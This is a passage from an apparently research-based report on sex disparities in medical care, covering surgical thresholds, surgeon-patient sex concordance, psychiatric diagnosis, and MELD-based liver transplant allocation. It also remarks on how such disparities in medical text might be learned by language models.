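The best diameter at which to repair an abdominal aortic aneurysm in women is still uncertain, because both rupture and repair are more dangerous for them than for men. Suppose that at 5.5 cm the yearly risk of fatal rupture is 1% for a man and 3% for a woman, and that repair kills 1.5% of men and 2.5% of women. The rupture risk avoided would match the risk of the operation after 18 months for the man and 10 months for the woman, giving her a stronger case for earlier repair. If repair killed 6% of women instead, this would take two years, and operating earlier could be a mistake. European and American societies of vascular surgeons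 suggest considering repair at about 5 cm in women, while English guidance from 2020 keeps 5.5 cm for everyone.

Doctors face a similar problem with aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. They judge its severity partly by the pressure difference across the valve, and often classify a difference of at least 40 millimetres of mercury as severe. But a small heart that pumps less blood with each beat produces a lower reading for the same narrowing. *Sex Disparities in Cardiovascular Disease*, a review, notes that this pattern is more common in women and may lead doctors to underestimate their disease and refer them late. Another common threshold, a valve opening smaller than 1 square centimetre, can overstate severity in small people, who need a smaller opening.

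Gil Llopis, Valls Serral and colleagues (2023), in *Does Gender Influence the Indication of Treatment and Long-Term Prognosis*, studied 452 patients with severe aortic stenosis at a hospital in Valencia. Surgeons or cardiologists replaced the valve in 43.4% of the women and 53.2% of the men. The women were about four years older, and after adjustment, age, other illnesses and symptoms independently predicted valve replacement, but sex did not. This is good evidence against a large bias in the final treatment decision, but a study of this size could miss a modest one, and it included only patients already diagnosed with severe stenosis.

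*A Review of Sex Differences in Patients with Aortic Stenosis* attributes women's lower referral rate largely to their different form of the disease, which leads doctors to watch and wait. It also reports that women survive better than men after doctors replace the valve through a catheter, so waiting may harm them more. *Aortic Stenosis*, another review, reports that guidelines recommend the same approach for both sexes because there is too little evidence on the best timing for women.

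### When surgeon and patient differ in sex

Christopher Wallis and colleagues reported in *JAMA Surgery* that patients in Ontario did slightly worse when their surgeon was of the other sex. They studied 1,320,108 patients who had common operations between 2007 and 2019. The main outcome was death, readmission to hospital or a major complication within 30 days, which happened to 14.9% of patients. After adjustment, its likelihood was 7% higher when patient and surgeon differed in sex. The difference appeared only among women, for whom the likelihood was 15% higher with male surgeons than with female surgeons.

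In *Sex discordance and postoperative outcomes*, the vascular surgeon Woo describes looking for a flaw in the study by Wallis and colleagues and becoming persuaded that the association was real. Woo accepts that the records can't establish a cause. Male surgeons may take harder cases, and the data could not distinguish a routine aneurysm repair from a difficult one. Wallis and colleagues had checked low-risk and high-risk operations separately, but each group still mixed easy and hard cases.

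Wallis, Jerath and colleagues (2023), in *Association between patient-surgeon gender concordance and mortality after surgery*, then studied 2,902,756 American patients aged 65 to 99. They adjusted for the characteristics of patients and surgeons and compared patients within the same hospital. These are the adjusted death rates within 30 days:

| | Male surgeon | Female surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Male patient | 2.0% | 1.7% |
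| Female patient | 1.5% | 1.3% |

Both men and women did slightly better with female surgeons, by 0.3 percentage points for men and 0.2 for women, so any benefit seems to come from the surgeon rather than from matching the surgeon's sex to the patient's. Wallis and colleagues called the differences too small to be clinically meaningful. Men died more often than women regardless of the surgeon's sex, the reverse of the pattern in bypass surgery. Few people would take men's higher death rate as proof of bias against them, and the same caution should apply to women's higher death rate after a bypass.

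*The association between physician sex and patient outcomes* (Heybati, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis co-authored by Wallis, also found slightly lower odds of death with female doctors (odds ratio 0.95). It covered surgery and other medical care, and rated 20 of its 35 studies as having a severe or critical risk of bias. In the nine studies of matching, patients, especially women, typically did better with a doctor of their own sex.

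Harder cases probably don't fully explain the differences in outcomes between male and female surgeons. *Impact of surgeon caseload, case mix, and team composition on gender disparities* (Blohm, LoMartire and colleagues, 2026) examined Swedish gallbladder removals. In the 39,369 operations from 2017 to 2019, patients of male surgeons had a 28% higher risk of surgical complications, after adjusting for the patient's weight, inflammation and other illnesses and for the surgeon's experience. Across all 150,509 operations since 2007, women did best with female surgeons. Since men performed about 95% of the operations on women in the American study, even a small added risk from having a surgeon of the other sex would affect many more women than men.

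### How much of the surgical gap is a disparity

Some of the difference in surgical care between men and women is a disparity, most clearly in who gets an operation and when. The knee experiment is strong evidence that doctors can give a woman different advice for the same disease, but its 34-point gap is a poor estimate of the average because it came from only two patients. At the centre where staff used a severity score, the adjusted gap was only 2 points, which suggests that the disparity depends on how doctors decide and that better ways of deciding can shrink it.

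Deaths after bypass surgery are much weaker evidence of unequal care. Recorded differences between patients explain more than half of women's excess odds of dying, women's narrower arteries could plausibly explain most of the rest, and matched men and women have similar long-term survival. The delay before surgery is the most likely disparity, but these studies measure it badly. For heart valves and aneurysms, the threshold for surgery may itself disadvantage women, so equal treatment rates among patients who meet it are weak evidence of equal care.

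Surgery therefore has a real disparity that medical text could carry into language models, but it is smaller than the raw gaps suggest. The argument that text transmits disparities also usually overlooks the effect of uniform rules. A model that learned the 5.5 cm aneurysm threshold from guidelines would give men and women the same advice, but that advice could still be worse for women.

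## Differences in psychiatric assessment

Psychiatrists diagnose mainly from what patients tell them and how patients behave, so they have no equivalent of the X-rays that surgeons can use to agree that a man's and a woman's knee arthritis is equally severe. Many use the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), in which the American Psychiatric Association lists the criteria for each disorder and how many a patient must meet. Researchers can write a case that meets those criteria exactly, so matched vignettes are the most direct way to find out whether clinicians give men and women different diagnoses for the same symptoms.

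### Personality disorders in matched vignettes

Most of these experiments concern personality disorders, which are lasting patterns of feeling and behaviour that cause distress or harm. Several of these disorders resemble gender stereotypes. Clinicians diagnose histrionic personality disorder (exaggerated emotion and attention-seeking) more often in women, and antisocial personality disorder (persistent disregard for other people's rights) more often in men.

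In *Sex bias in the diagnosis of histrionic and antisocial personality disorders* (Ford and Widiger, 1989), 266 of the 354 psychologists tested made diagnoses from case histories of a man, a woman or a patient of unspecified sex. One case met the criteria for histrionic personality disorder, one met those for antisocial personality disorder, and one had some features of both but not enough for either. Kolker's dissertation, *An investigation of diagnostic sex bias for narcissistic personality disorder* (1994), reviews the early experiments and reports the results. In the histrionic case, psychologists diagnosed histrionic personality disorder in 76% of the women and 44% of the men. In the antisocial case, they diagnosed antisocial personality disorder in 42% of the men and 15% of the women, and histrionic personality disorder in 46% of the women.

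The other 88 psychologists judged whether individual behaviours from the case histories met particular criteria, and the patient's sex generally made no difference. Sex therefore affected the diagnosis psychologists gave more than their judgment of the behaviour itself. Ford and Widiger concluded that the stereotypes are tied to the diagnostic labels, and that training clinicians to follow the criteria would help more than rewriting the criteria.

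Some of these gaps may reflect base rates, meaning how common a disorder is in each group, rather than bias. A clinician who knows that antisocial personality disorder is more common in men could reasonably lean towards that diagnosis for a man when the evidence is unclear. That might account for the results of an influential 1978 experiment by Warner, who gave 175 mental health professionals in Denver a case with mixed features. They diagnosed histrionic personality disorder in 76% of female patients and 49% of male patients, and antisocial personality disorder in 22% and 41% respectively. Base rates explain Ford and Widiger's results less well, because the patient's sex had the most effect in cases that met the full criteria.

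Kolker tested the base-rate explanation by studying how 372 clinicians diagnosed narcissistic personality disorder (grandiosity and a need for admiration), for which the DSM then gave no sex ratio. The clinicians overdiagnosed it in men and underdiagnosed it in women. That pattern could not have come from the manual, but it might have come from their own patients.

Other experiments found little or no difference by sex. Henry and Cohen gave 65 psychiatrists a textbook case of borderline personality disorder (unstable moods, self-image and relationships), and the psychiatrists diagnosed it in 50% of the male patients and 54% of the female patients. Loring and Powell's 1988 study is harder to classify. They asked 290 psychiatrists to diagnose a clear case of schizophrenia and a clear case of dependent personality disorder (an excessive need to be looked after), and varied the patient's sex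 and race. *The (Mis)Diagnosis of Mental Disorder in African Americans* (Neighbors, 2024) reports that the psychiatrists were most often correct when the case mentioned neither sex nor race.

In the dependent case, 62% of psychiatrists were correct when the patient's sex was missing, 52% for a white man, 39% for a white woman and 33% for a Black woman. A stereotype of women as dependent should have produced the opposite order. But if the psychiatrists were split equally among the five versions, only about 58 read each one, and chance could easily produce the gap between the white man and the white woman. For the schizophrenia case, tutor2u's *Schizophrenia* (2021), a set of revision notes for school students, gives 56% for men and 20% for women. That gap would mean that psychiatrists often missed a severe illness in women, but second-hand figures from revision notes are weak evidence for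 that claim.

### Whether the effects held

The closest modern replication studied different disorders. In *Sex bias in classifying borderline and narcissistic personality disorder*, Braamhorst, Lobbestael and colleagues (2015) gave 180 Dutch psychologists, nearly all in postgraduate training, two cases each, so 45 people read each version. One case had three features of borderline and three of narcissistic personality disorder, though either diagnosis requires five. The other, a control, described avoidant personality disorder, which the researchers thought equally common in men and women.

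| Case history | Diagnosis | Male version | Female version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | Borderline | 51% | 51% |
| Narcissistic | Narcissistic | 42% | 40% |
| Avoidant | Avoidant | 22% | 36% |
| Mixed | Borderline only | 2% | 27% |
| Mixed | Narcissistic only | 11% | 11% |

The patient's sex had no significant effect in the clear cases and a large one in the unclear case, the reverse of what Ford and Widiger found and of what Braamhorst and colleagues had predicted. With 45 readers per version, the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 30 percentage points. The lack of a significant effect in the clear cases is therefore evidence against a gap as wide as the one in Ford and Widiger's histrionic case, but the study could have missed a gap of 10 points. The difference in the unclear case is also smaller than it looks, because three psychologists gave the man both diagnoses. When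 they are counted, 12 psychologists diagnosed the woman as borderline and 4 diagnosed the man as borderline.

Braamhorst and colleagues attribute the effect to base rates, since women make up about 75% of patients with a borderline diagnosis in clinical samples. But the patient in the mixed case met only three criteria, and the manual requires five whatever the base rate. More than a quarter of the psychologists still gave the woman the diagnosis. The base rate is also uncertain. The review *Why are women diagnosed borderline more than men?* attributes the ratio in clinics largely to which patients end up there, and considers the evidence for diagnostic bias too modest to explain a wide gap.

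Becker and Lamb (1994) examined the distinction between borderline personality disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder, which probably matters more to patients. The two share symptoms such as anger and emotional numbness, but the first diagnosis places the problem in the patient's personality and the second in something that happened to the patient. Braamhorst and colleagues list this study among those that found sex bias in borderline diagnoses. The list should be treated with some caution because it also includes a 1990 experiment by Adler, Drake and Teague in which, according to Kolker, about half of the patients of each sex were rated as borderline.

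Morey and Ochoa (1989) came closer to ordinary practice by asking 291 psychologists and psychiatrists to diagnose one of their own patients and then rate that patient on every DSM criterion. The diagnosis conflicted with the ratings in 72% of cases, but most of these errors had little to do with the patient's sex. Clinicians showed only a marginal tendency to overdiagnose borderline personality disorder in women and antisocial personality disorder in men, and no tendency to overdiagnose histrionic personality disorder in either sex.

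### Chest pain read as anxiety

Heart attacks and panic attacks share many symptoms, including chest pain, breathlessness, sweating, a pounding heart and fear. A doctor who expects anxiety in women can mistake a woman's heart attack for a panic attack. The idea that women's chest pain is often nervous in origin goes back at least to William Osler's lectures on "pseudo-angina" in the 1890s.

Suppose a man and a woman arrive with the same chest pain, and heart disease is the cause in 25% of such men and 15% of such women. A difference in that direction is realistic, because many more of the Swedish women than men had no significant narrowing of the heart's arteries. Both patients mention being under stress. If stress is slightly more common among people whose pain has another cause, it should lower the odds of heart disease by, say, a fifth for both. The man's chance falls to 21% and the woman's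 to 12%. A doctor who tests everyone with a chance above 2% will test both.

Suppose a doctor treats a man's stress as a result of his pain but a woman's stress as the cause of hers, and so cuts her estimated odds of heart disease by nine tenths. Her estimated chance falls to 1.7%, and the doctor diagnoses anxiety and sends her home without testing her, though about 12 in every 100 such women have heart disease. The lower base rate in women justified a lower estimate, but not skipping the test.

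When a doctor mistakes a woman's heart disease for anxiety, the error is hard for the doctor to discover. If nobody measured her troponin, her record contains only the word "anxiety", which gives the next doctor another reason to discount her pain. Even a normal X-ray of the large arteries does not prove that anxiety was responsible, because disease in the heart's smallest vessels can cause chest pain without showing up on it. The opposite mistake can hurt men, if doctors repeat heart tests on a man with panic disorder and nobody treats the panic.

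Evidence that doctors mistake heart disease for anxiety in women with chest pain is indirect. *Unequal Relief* found that emergency staff were less likely to class women with acute heart disease as highly urgent, but this does not establish that they suspected anxiety. In the Swedish exam experiment, doctors proposed more tranquillisers for a woman with irritable bowel syndrome than for a man. That experiment isolates the effect of the patient's sex, but for a different illness. It makes a similar mistake with chest pain plausible, but does not measure how often doctors make it.

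### Autism and ADHD recognised late

Clinicians have long diagnosed about four boys with autism for every girl. Caroline Fyfe and colleagues followed about 2.7 million people born in Sweden since 1985, of whom 78,522 received an autism diagnosis. According to BMJ Group's *Study raises questions around why female individuals are diagnosed later than males*, the rate of diagnosis peaked at 645.5 per 100,000 a year in boys aged 10 to 14, and at 602.6 in girls and young women aged 15 to 19. Psychiatric News' *Is Autism a Predominantly Male Disorder?* (2026) gives the male-to-female ratios for 2022 as 3 to 1 at age 10 and 1.2 to 1 at age 20.

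Norwegian data look similar. In *Age at Autism Diagnosis in the Norwegian Mother, Father, and Child Cohort*, girls made up 17.7% of children diagnosed by the age of 8 and 55.1% of those diagnosed at 15 or later. The gap was wider among American adults, for whom *Autism Diagnosis Among US Children and Adults, 2011-2022* reports that the male-to-female ratio fell only from 3.45 to 2.60.

The usual explanation for missed autism in girls is that early descriptions of autism relied mostly on boys, so parents and teachers learned to look for signs typical of boys. Some girls also hide their difficulties by copying how other children behave, which researchers call camouflaging. On this account, friendships become too complicated to copy by adolescence, these girls become anxious or depressed, and clinicians treat the anxiety or depression without checking for autism.

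Swedish records fit this sequence. *Sex differences in psychiatric diagnoses preceding autism diagnosis* covers 72,331 autistic people, diagnosed at a mean age of 14.6 years for females and 12.2 for males. Before their autism diagnosis, 27.0% of the females and 9.7% of the males had already been diagnosed with an anxiety disorder, and 21.4% and 9.4% with depression. Anne Cary, a patient advocate who wrote an editorial on Fyfe and colleagues' study, argues that women waiting for an autism diagnosis are likely to be misdiagnosed, especially with mood and personality disorders.

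The records cannot show how many of those earlier diagnoses were mistakes. Autistic people can also be anxious, anxiety and depression are generally more common in teenage girls than in teenage boys, and the girls had two more years in which to receive diagnoses.

The newer *Changes in the profile of adults diagnosed as autistic since 2010* (Sadik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2026) makes the female catch-up look less straightforward. In the study, women had overtaken men in new adult diagnoses, at 10.2 against 6.7 per 10,000 a year in the UK in 2023 and 9.4 against 8.0 in Sweden in 2021. Late recognition alone could produce this, because people first diagnosed as adults are those whom clinicians missed in childhood. If clinicians missed more girls than boys, most of those adults will be women.

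But clinicians have now diagnosed about 4% of people aged 16 to 20 in both countries, while population surveys find autistic features in about 1%, with 3.5 males for every female. Sadik and colleagues say they cannot rule out that clinicians are mistaking other mental health problems for autism, particularly in women. The proportion of newly diagnosed British adults with a history of anxiety rose from 28.7% in 2010 to 58.3% in 2023, which could fit either explanation. Some of that rise reflects more anxiety diagnoses in general, since the proportion among comparable adults without autism grew faster in relative terms, from 8.2% to 21.9%.

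If the surveys are accurate, women are being overdiagnosed. But the survey questions may miss the same girls that clinicians miss, which would mean that girls have been underdiagnosed for decades. Both could be true of different patients.

Attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) raises the same problem. Clinicians diagnose it more often in boys than in girls, and the gap narrows by adulthood. Teachers are more likely to refer a boy who disrupts lessons because he cannot sit still than a girl who cannot concentrate, who may only do badly in them. Among the autistic people in the Swedish register, 27.4% of males and 24.5% of females had an ADHD diagnosis before their autism diagnosis, although the females had had longer to receive one. This difference is consistent with late recognition of ADHD in females, but also with ADHD being somewhat rarer in them.

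### Depression missed in men

Clinicians diagnose depression considerably more often in women, and men are the group at risk of being overlooked. Some of the difference may be real, but depressed men may also be less likely to see a doctor, or may complain of bad sleep, irritability or drinking rather than sadness. A doctor who thinks of depression as more of a woman's illness may not ask the questions that would reveal it.

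*Gender Differences in Depression Detection* (Potts, Burnam and Wells, 1991) compared the judgments of 523 clinicians on 23,101 patients with the results of a standardized interview. Among patients who were depressed according to the interview, medical practitioners were less likely to recognise depression in men than in women. Mental health specialists were more likely to diagnose depression in women than in men when the interview did not indicate it. Both differences remained after adjustment for severity and other factors.

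Missed and false diagnoses can together distort the recorded gender ratio. Suppose 100 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women are depressed. Clinicians recognise 50 of the depressed men and 60 of the depressed women, and wrongly diagnose 5% of the other men and 8% of the other women. They will record depression in 95 men and 132 women, a female-to-male ratio of 1.4, although the true rates are identical. A model trained on those records would learn that depression is more common in women, and no one could detect the errors from the records alone.

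The only vignette experiment on depression in this report points in the opposite direction. In *Race, Gender, and Psychiatrists' Diagnosis and Treatment of Major Depression*, 321 psychiatrists at a 2002 conference watched a video of a 73-year-old patient with depression, played from the same script by a white man, a white woman, an African-American man or an African-American woman. About 85% of the psychiatrists who saw a man diagnosed depression, compared with 77% of those who saw a woman, and the two groups recommended antidepressants about equally often. The result is fragile, because the planned comparison of the four videos found no significant difference. Only a later analysis that combined the videos by sex did, with odds of diagnosis 1.8 times as high for the men (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 3.26). As in the knee experiment, differences between the individual actors could also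 explain the result.

These results do not contradict Potts and colleagues. The actors recited every symptom, so the experiment could not show how often depression is missed because a reluctant man doesn't mention his low mood. The experiment also tested psychiatrists, whereas the clinicians who missed depression in men in the earlier study were medical practitioners.

### Why psychiatric disparities are harder to judge

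Psychiatry has no blood test or scan to settle who has a disorder, so the best available check on a clinician's diagnosis is usually a structured interview based on the same kind of criteria. If those criteria describe one sex better than the other, the diagnosis and the interview will be wrong in the same way.

Widiger and Spitzer, as summarized by Kolker, distinguish several possible sources of an unequal sex ratio in a diagnosis. The clinic may attract more of one sex, clinicians may assess men and women differently, or the criteria may favour one sex. Upbringing and social opportunity may also make the disorder more common in one sex, in which case the ratio is real even if its causes are unfair. Vignettes mainly test for uneven assessment. When a case is written to meet the DSM criteria, identical diagnoses for men and women would not show whether the criteria fit women as well as men.

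*Effect of diagnostic criteria on the ratio of male to female schizophrenic patients* reports that broad definitions of schizophrenia consistently gave equal rates in men and women, while strict ones gave higher rates in men. Neither ratio is evidence of bias on its own. A strict definition developed mainly from male patients could exclude women who have schizophrenia, but it could also correctly exclude women who have a different condition.

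Without a blood test for psychiatric diagnoses, researchers could partly check them by following people for years to see whether each diagnosis lasts and whether the treatment for it helps. If women with a borderline diagnosis improved mainly after clinicians reclassified them as autistic or traumatised, that would be much better evidence of misdiagnosis than any sex ratio.

### Which patterns rest on experiments

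Experiments best support the claim that a patient's sex can change which personality disorder clinicians diagnose. The 1989 study found a large effect for histrionic and antisocial personality disorder, but the Dutch study found one only in an unclear case, and several others found none, so the effect probably varies with the disorder and the clinician. The experimental evidence that clinicians mistake physical illness for anxiety comes from bowel symptoms, and applying it to chest pain is an inference.

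The evidence on autism and ADHD consists only of diagnosis rates. Those rates establish beyond reasonable doubt that girls in Sweden and Norway receive autism diagnoses later than boys, but not how much of the delay is a disparity. The evidence on missed depression in men is stronger because Potts and colleagues compared diagnoses with an independent interview, but their data are 35 years old. Psychiatry therefore gives some evidence that care is unequal, though less than surgery does, and the sex ratios in its records are a poor guide to the true ratios for anyone judging models that assign psychiatric cases to women.

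## Differences in access to kidney and liver transplants

Researchers usually have to infer unequal treatment from doctors' decisions. In liver transplantation, the decision depends largely on a formula, so researchers can see which part of the formula disadvantages women. Too few livers are available for everyone who needs one, so many countries offer each liver to the sickest suitable patient first. They rank patients by the MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), which uses blood tests to estimate how soon a patient with liver failure will die. The United States adopted it in 2002 and Germany in December 2006.

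### How the formula undercounts women's illness

*Comparison of Postoperative MELD‐Based Scores in Predicting Mortality After Liver Transplantation* gives the original formula, in which ln is the natural logarithm:

MELD = 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.20 × ln(INR) + 6.43

Bilirubin is a yellow pigment that a healthy liver clears from the blood, and INR measures how slowly the blood clots. Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that the kidneys filter out, so a high level suggests the kidneys are failing too. Values below 1 count as 1, and creatinine above 4 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) counts as 4.

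Women have less muscle than men on average and produce less creatinine, so a woman's level can look healthier than a man's when their kidneys work equally badly. Kidney doctors adjust for this when they convert creatinine into an estimated filtration rate, the volume of blood the kidneys clean each minute. The standard equation, CKD-EPI, divides a woman's creatinine by 0.7 and a man's by 0.9. The original MELD score uses creatinine without adjusting for sex.

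Suppose a man and a woman, both aged 55, have identical liver tests and equally damaged kidneys.

| | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 1.1 mg/dL | 1.4 mg/dL |
| Estimated filtration rate (mL per minute) | 59 | 59 |
| Points for creatinine | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| Points for bilirubin of 3 mg/dL | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Points for INR of 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Constant | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| MELD score | 16.0 | 18.3 |

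The man scores 2.3 points more, which is 9.57 × ln(1.4/1.1). In the formula, every ten points multiply the predicted rate of death by about 2.7, so his predicted rate is about 26% higher, although the two patients differ only in how much creatinine their muscles make.

The gap is about 2.3 points for any such pair in which the woman's creatinine is at least 1 and the man's is no more than 4. It shrinks when the woman's creatinine is below 1, and disappears when both have healthy kidneys because the formula counts both values as 1. There is also no gap between patients on dialysis, since the formula gives all of them a creatinine of 4. The formula therefore disadvantages women whose kidneys are failing but who are not yet on dialysis.

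Wiering, Aigner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Sex-Based Inequity in the MELD Score-Based Allocation System for Liver Transplantation*, measured the effect in Germany. Among liver recipients not on dialysis, creatinine was 0.94 mg/dL in women and 1.04 in men. The women's level was equivalent to 1.19 in men. Using the converted value would give women up to three more MELD points and would raise the scores of 63.7% of female candidates not on dialysis.

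This is an example of what Ruiz and Verbrugge called assuming equality where there are genuine differences, and it can happen even when doctors don't think less of female patients.

### Transplant rates in Germany, Spain and France

Wiering and colleagues analysed 20,018 adults who joined the German liver transplant waiting list between 2003 and 2017. The hazard ratio for a transplant in women compared with men was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.98) before Germany adopted MELD and 0.77 (0.74 to 0.81) afterwards. They estimate that up to 731 more transplants would have gone to women under equal access, about one in twelve of all transplants in the period.

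The timing fits the creatinine explanation but does not prove it, because MELD also brought other changes, including exception points. These raise the rank of patients whose blood tests understate their risk of dying. Most of these points go to people with liver cancer, whose livers may still work well, and only 20.4% of the liver cancer patients in the German data were women. Candidates with exception points received livers at 1.61 times the rate of those without. Among recipients, 40.2% of men and 37.5% of women had exception points. Men's advantage from the points reflects need if the points match the danger of the cancer, but if they exceed it, the system favours men for a reason unrelated to creatinine.

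The gap also widened in the United States, where women's transplant rates were 9% below men's before MELD and 14% below afterwards, according to *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents*.

Spain has the highest rate of deceased donation in the world, so its waits are short. Tejedor, Neria and colleagues (2024) studied 14,385 Spanish liver transplant candidates listed between 2000 and 2022 in *Women Are Also Disadvantaged in Accessing Transplant Outside the United States*. Women's odds of a transplant were 0.78 times men's (0.63 to 0.97) after adjustment for age, height, blood group and MELD score. Women waited 199 days on average and men 173. The unadjusted difference in transplants was small, with 79% of women and 82% of men eventually receiving a liver. Only 5,475 of the patients had a recorded MELD score, so the adjusted estimate is less reliable than the size of the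 study suggests.

The study by Tejedor and colleagues doesn't establish that the Spanish gap closed. They report that it has eased, with no significant difference in 2011–2016 or 2017–2022, but the odds ratios for those periods (0.82 and 0.77) were close to the overall figure. The confidence intervals include 1 mainly because each period has fewer patients. Waiting times did shrink, to 104 days for women and 89 for men in the latest period. That 15-day difference probably matters less to a patient's survival than the 65-day difference in 2000–2010.

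Transplant waiting lists leave out patients whom no doctor referred. In *Disparities in transplant access and outcomes after first cirrhosis decompensation*, Ursic Bedoya, De Choudens and colleagues (2025) used French national health data to follow 65,771 people aged 18 to 70 from their first hospital stay for decompensated cirrhosis. Cirrhosis is severe scarring of the liver, and it decompensates when the liver can no longer cope, causing problems such as jaundice, internal bleeding or fluid in the abdomen. Only 5.5% of the patients received a transplant. The hazard ratio for transplant in women compared with men was 0.84 before adjustment and 0.75 (0.69 to 0.81) after it.

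The gap widened with adjustment, which is unusual. One likely reason is that alcohol caused most of the cirrhosis in the cohort and lowered a patient's chance of a transplant. Spanish data suggest that alcohol-related disease is much less common among women, which would have given them an advantage that the adjustment removed. The French records contain no MELD scores or waiting-list information, so they cannot show whether women were less ill, whether doctors referred fewer of them, or whether women waited longer once listed.

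### Telling need from access

Men may receive more liver transplants because more of them need one. In *Sex Differences in Risk of Adverse Liver Events in Patients With Cirrhosis*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) matched 169,711 American men with cirrhosis to the same number of women by age, cause of cirrhosis, other illnesses and type of insurance. Men developed liver cancer at 2.10 times the rate of women, decompensated at 1.16 times the rate and received transplants at 1.63 times the rate.

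A ratio like that last one mixes differences in need with differences in access. Suppose that among 1,000 men and 1,000 women with cirrhosis, 200 men and 125 women become ill enough to need a new liver, and 100 of those men and 50 of those women get one. Men receive twice as many transplants. Need explains a factor of 1.6 (200 against 125), and access explains the remaining factor of 1.25, because 50% of the men in need get a liver and only 40% of the women do. A study that counts transplants among everyone with cirrhosis would measure only the combined factor of 2.

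Shi and colleagues' data allow a rough separation of differences in access from differences in disease. Compared with women, men had a hazard ratio of 2.42 for transplants because of liver cancer, not far above their 2.10 for getting the cancer. For all other liver transplants it was 1.48, while men's risk of decompensation was only 16% higher. Unequal access could explain some of that gap outside cancer. But decompensation ranges from mild to fatal, and the insurance claims data contain no MELD scores, which measure the severity of liver disease, so the men may also have been sicker.

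Studies that start at the waiting list and adjust for MELD scores come closer to measuring access alone. But MELD understates some women's need, so adjusting for it can hide part of the disparity. Adjusting for emergency staff's urgency ratings can have the same effect.

If women die on the waiting list more often than men with the same MELD score, the score underestimates how sick they are. Rodríguez-Perálvarez, de la Rosa and colleagues (2024), in *GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities*, found this among 6,071 Spanish candidates listed from 2016 to 2021. Women's adjusted risk of dying or becoming too sick for surgery within 90 days was 1.57 times men's. Only 74 women had either outcome, so the confidence interval is wide (1.09 to 2.28), and the unadjusted difference (5.4% against 4.5%) was not significant. Tejedor and colleagues, whose Spanish data cover the same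 years, found no difference once they included MELD (hazard ratio 1.01). They followed patients for their whole wait and lacked scores for most of them, which may account for the disagreement.

After two years, 23.9% of the women and 24.3% of the men on the German waiting list had died or become too ill for a transplant. Women's risk at any given moment was lower (hazard ratio 0.86), but they waited longer, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The 731 missing transplants therefore did not lead to visibly more deaths among women on the list. This is the best evidence against treating the whole German gap as unmet need, though women were still harmed by staying ill for longer.

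### Livers that do not fit

Women's smaller average body size puts them at a disadvantage even when their scores are accurate. A liver from a large donor may not fit in a small abdomen, so surgeons turn down some livers for short patients but would accept them for tall ones. In Kwong, Lake and colleagues' *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, which summarizes American transplant records, 61% of deceased liver donors were men. Kočar, Blagotinšek Cokan and colleagues (2025), in *The importance of sex dimorphism in liver metabolism and progressive liver diseases*, add that small livers often go to children.

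In the German data, adjusting for height raised women's hazard ratio from 0.77 to 0.85, a bigger change than adjusting for liver cancer made. Height seems to explain even more in the United States. Tanaka, Shane and Lai (2025), in *Sex and body size disparities under MELD 3.0*, analysed 60,159 candidates listed between 2020 and 2024. Before the recent change in the American score, women's odds of a transplant were 0.86 times men's. After accounting for height, the ratio was 1.01. Among candidates at least 166 cm tall, a small gap remained (a ratio of 0.92), perhaps because the men were still taller.

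Whether this counts as a disparity depends on whether one looks at the surgeon's decision or the allocation rules. A surgeon who declines an oversized liver for a small woman is making a sound medical decision, but the people who set the rules know that small patients will be offered fewer usable livers and choose not to adjust for it. The fixed threshold for aneurysm repair raises the same issue.

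Extra points could compensate short patients by moving them up the ranking, which would give them an earlier chance at each small liver. Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation*, cite research suggesting that one or two points for the shortest 8% of female candidates would be enough to reduce deaths among them.

Surgeons can also transplant part of a liver, which then regrows. Few patients in Spain received a split liver, but women were about twice as likely as men to get one (1.9% against 0.9%). Living donors also give only part of their liver. In the year from July 2023, American women received 270 of the 529 living-donor livers that went to candidates aged 12 or over, although they made up only about two fifths of the waiting list.

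### Two ways to correct the score

In July 2023 the United States switched to MELD 3.0. It adds 1.33 points for women, includes albumin, a protein the liver makes, and lowers the ceiling on creatinine from 4 to 3 mg/dL. The full formula, in which Na is sodium, is:

MELD 3.0 = 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 × ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 × (137 − Na) − 0.24 × (137 − Na) × ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 × ln(INR) + 11.14 × ln(creatinine) + 1.85 × (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 × (3.5 − albumin) × ln(creatinine) + 6

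*Comparison of Mortality Prediction Between the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease-3.0 (MELD-3.0)* gives the same version.

Under the new formula, with normal sodium and an albumin of 3.5, the man in the worked example gets 3.7 points for creatinine and the woman gets 1.1. Her 1.33 extra points bring her to 2.4, so he is still about 1.4 points ahead. With an albumin of 2.5, he is 0.9 ahead. The new formula narrows the gap but doesn't close it, partly because it gives creatinine more weight at normal albumin levels than the old one did.

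A woman with healthy kidneys, by contrast, lost nothing under the old formula but still gets the 1.33 points, which puts her ahead of a man with identical liver tests and equally healthy kidneys. As a correction for creatinine, a flat bonus is too large for some women and too small for others. MELD 3.0 may still predict deaths well, because its developers set the bonus to fit data on who died on the waiting list, and women's risk may be higher for reasons besides creatinine.

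GEMA, the Gender-Equity Model for Liver Allocation, addresses the cause directly by replacing creatinine with the Royal Free filtration rate, an estimate of kidney function, so the correction varies from patient to patient. Rodríguez-Perálvarez and colleagues tested GEMA-Na, the version that includes sodium, against MELD 3.0 in the Spanish data. Being a woman was an independent risk factor for death or removal from the waiting list under the older scores, but it was no longer significant under either GEMA-Na or MELD 3.0.

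| Average score of Spanish candidates | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Original MELD | 13.9 | 13.7 |
| MELD 3.0 | 16.3 | 14.6 |
| GEMA-Na | 17.0 | 16.1 |

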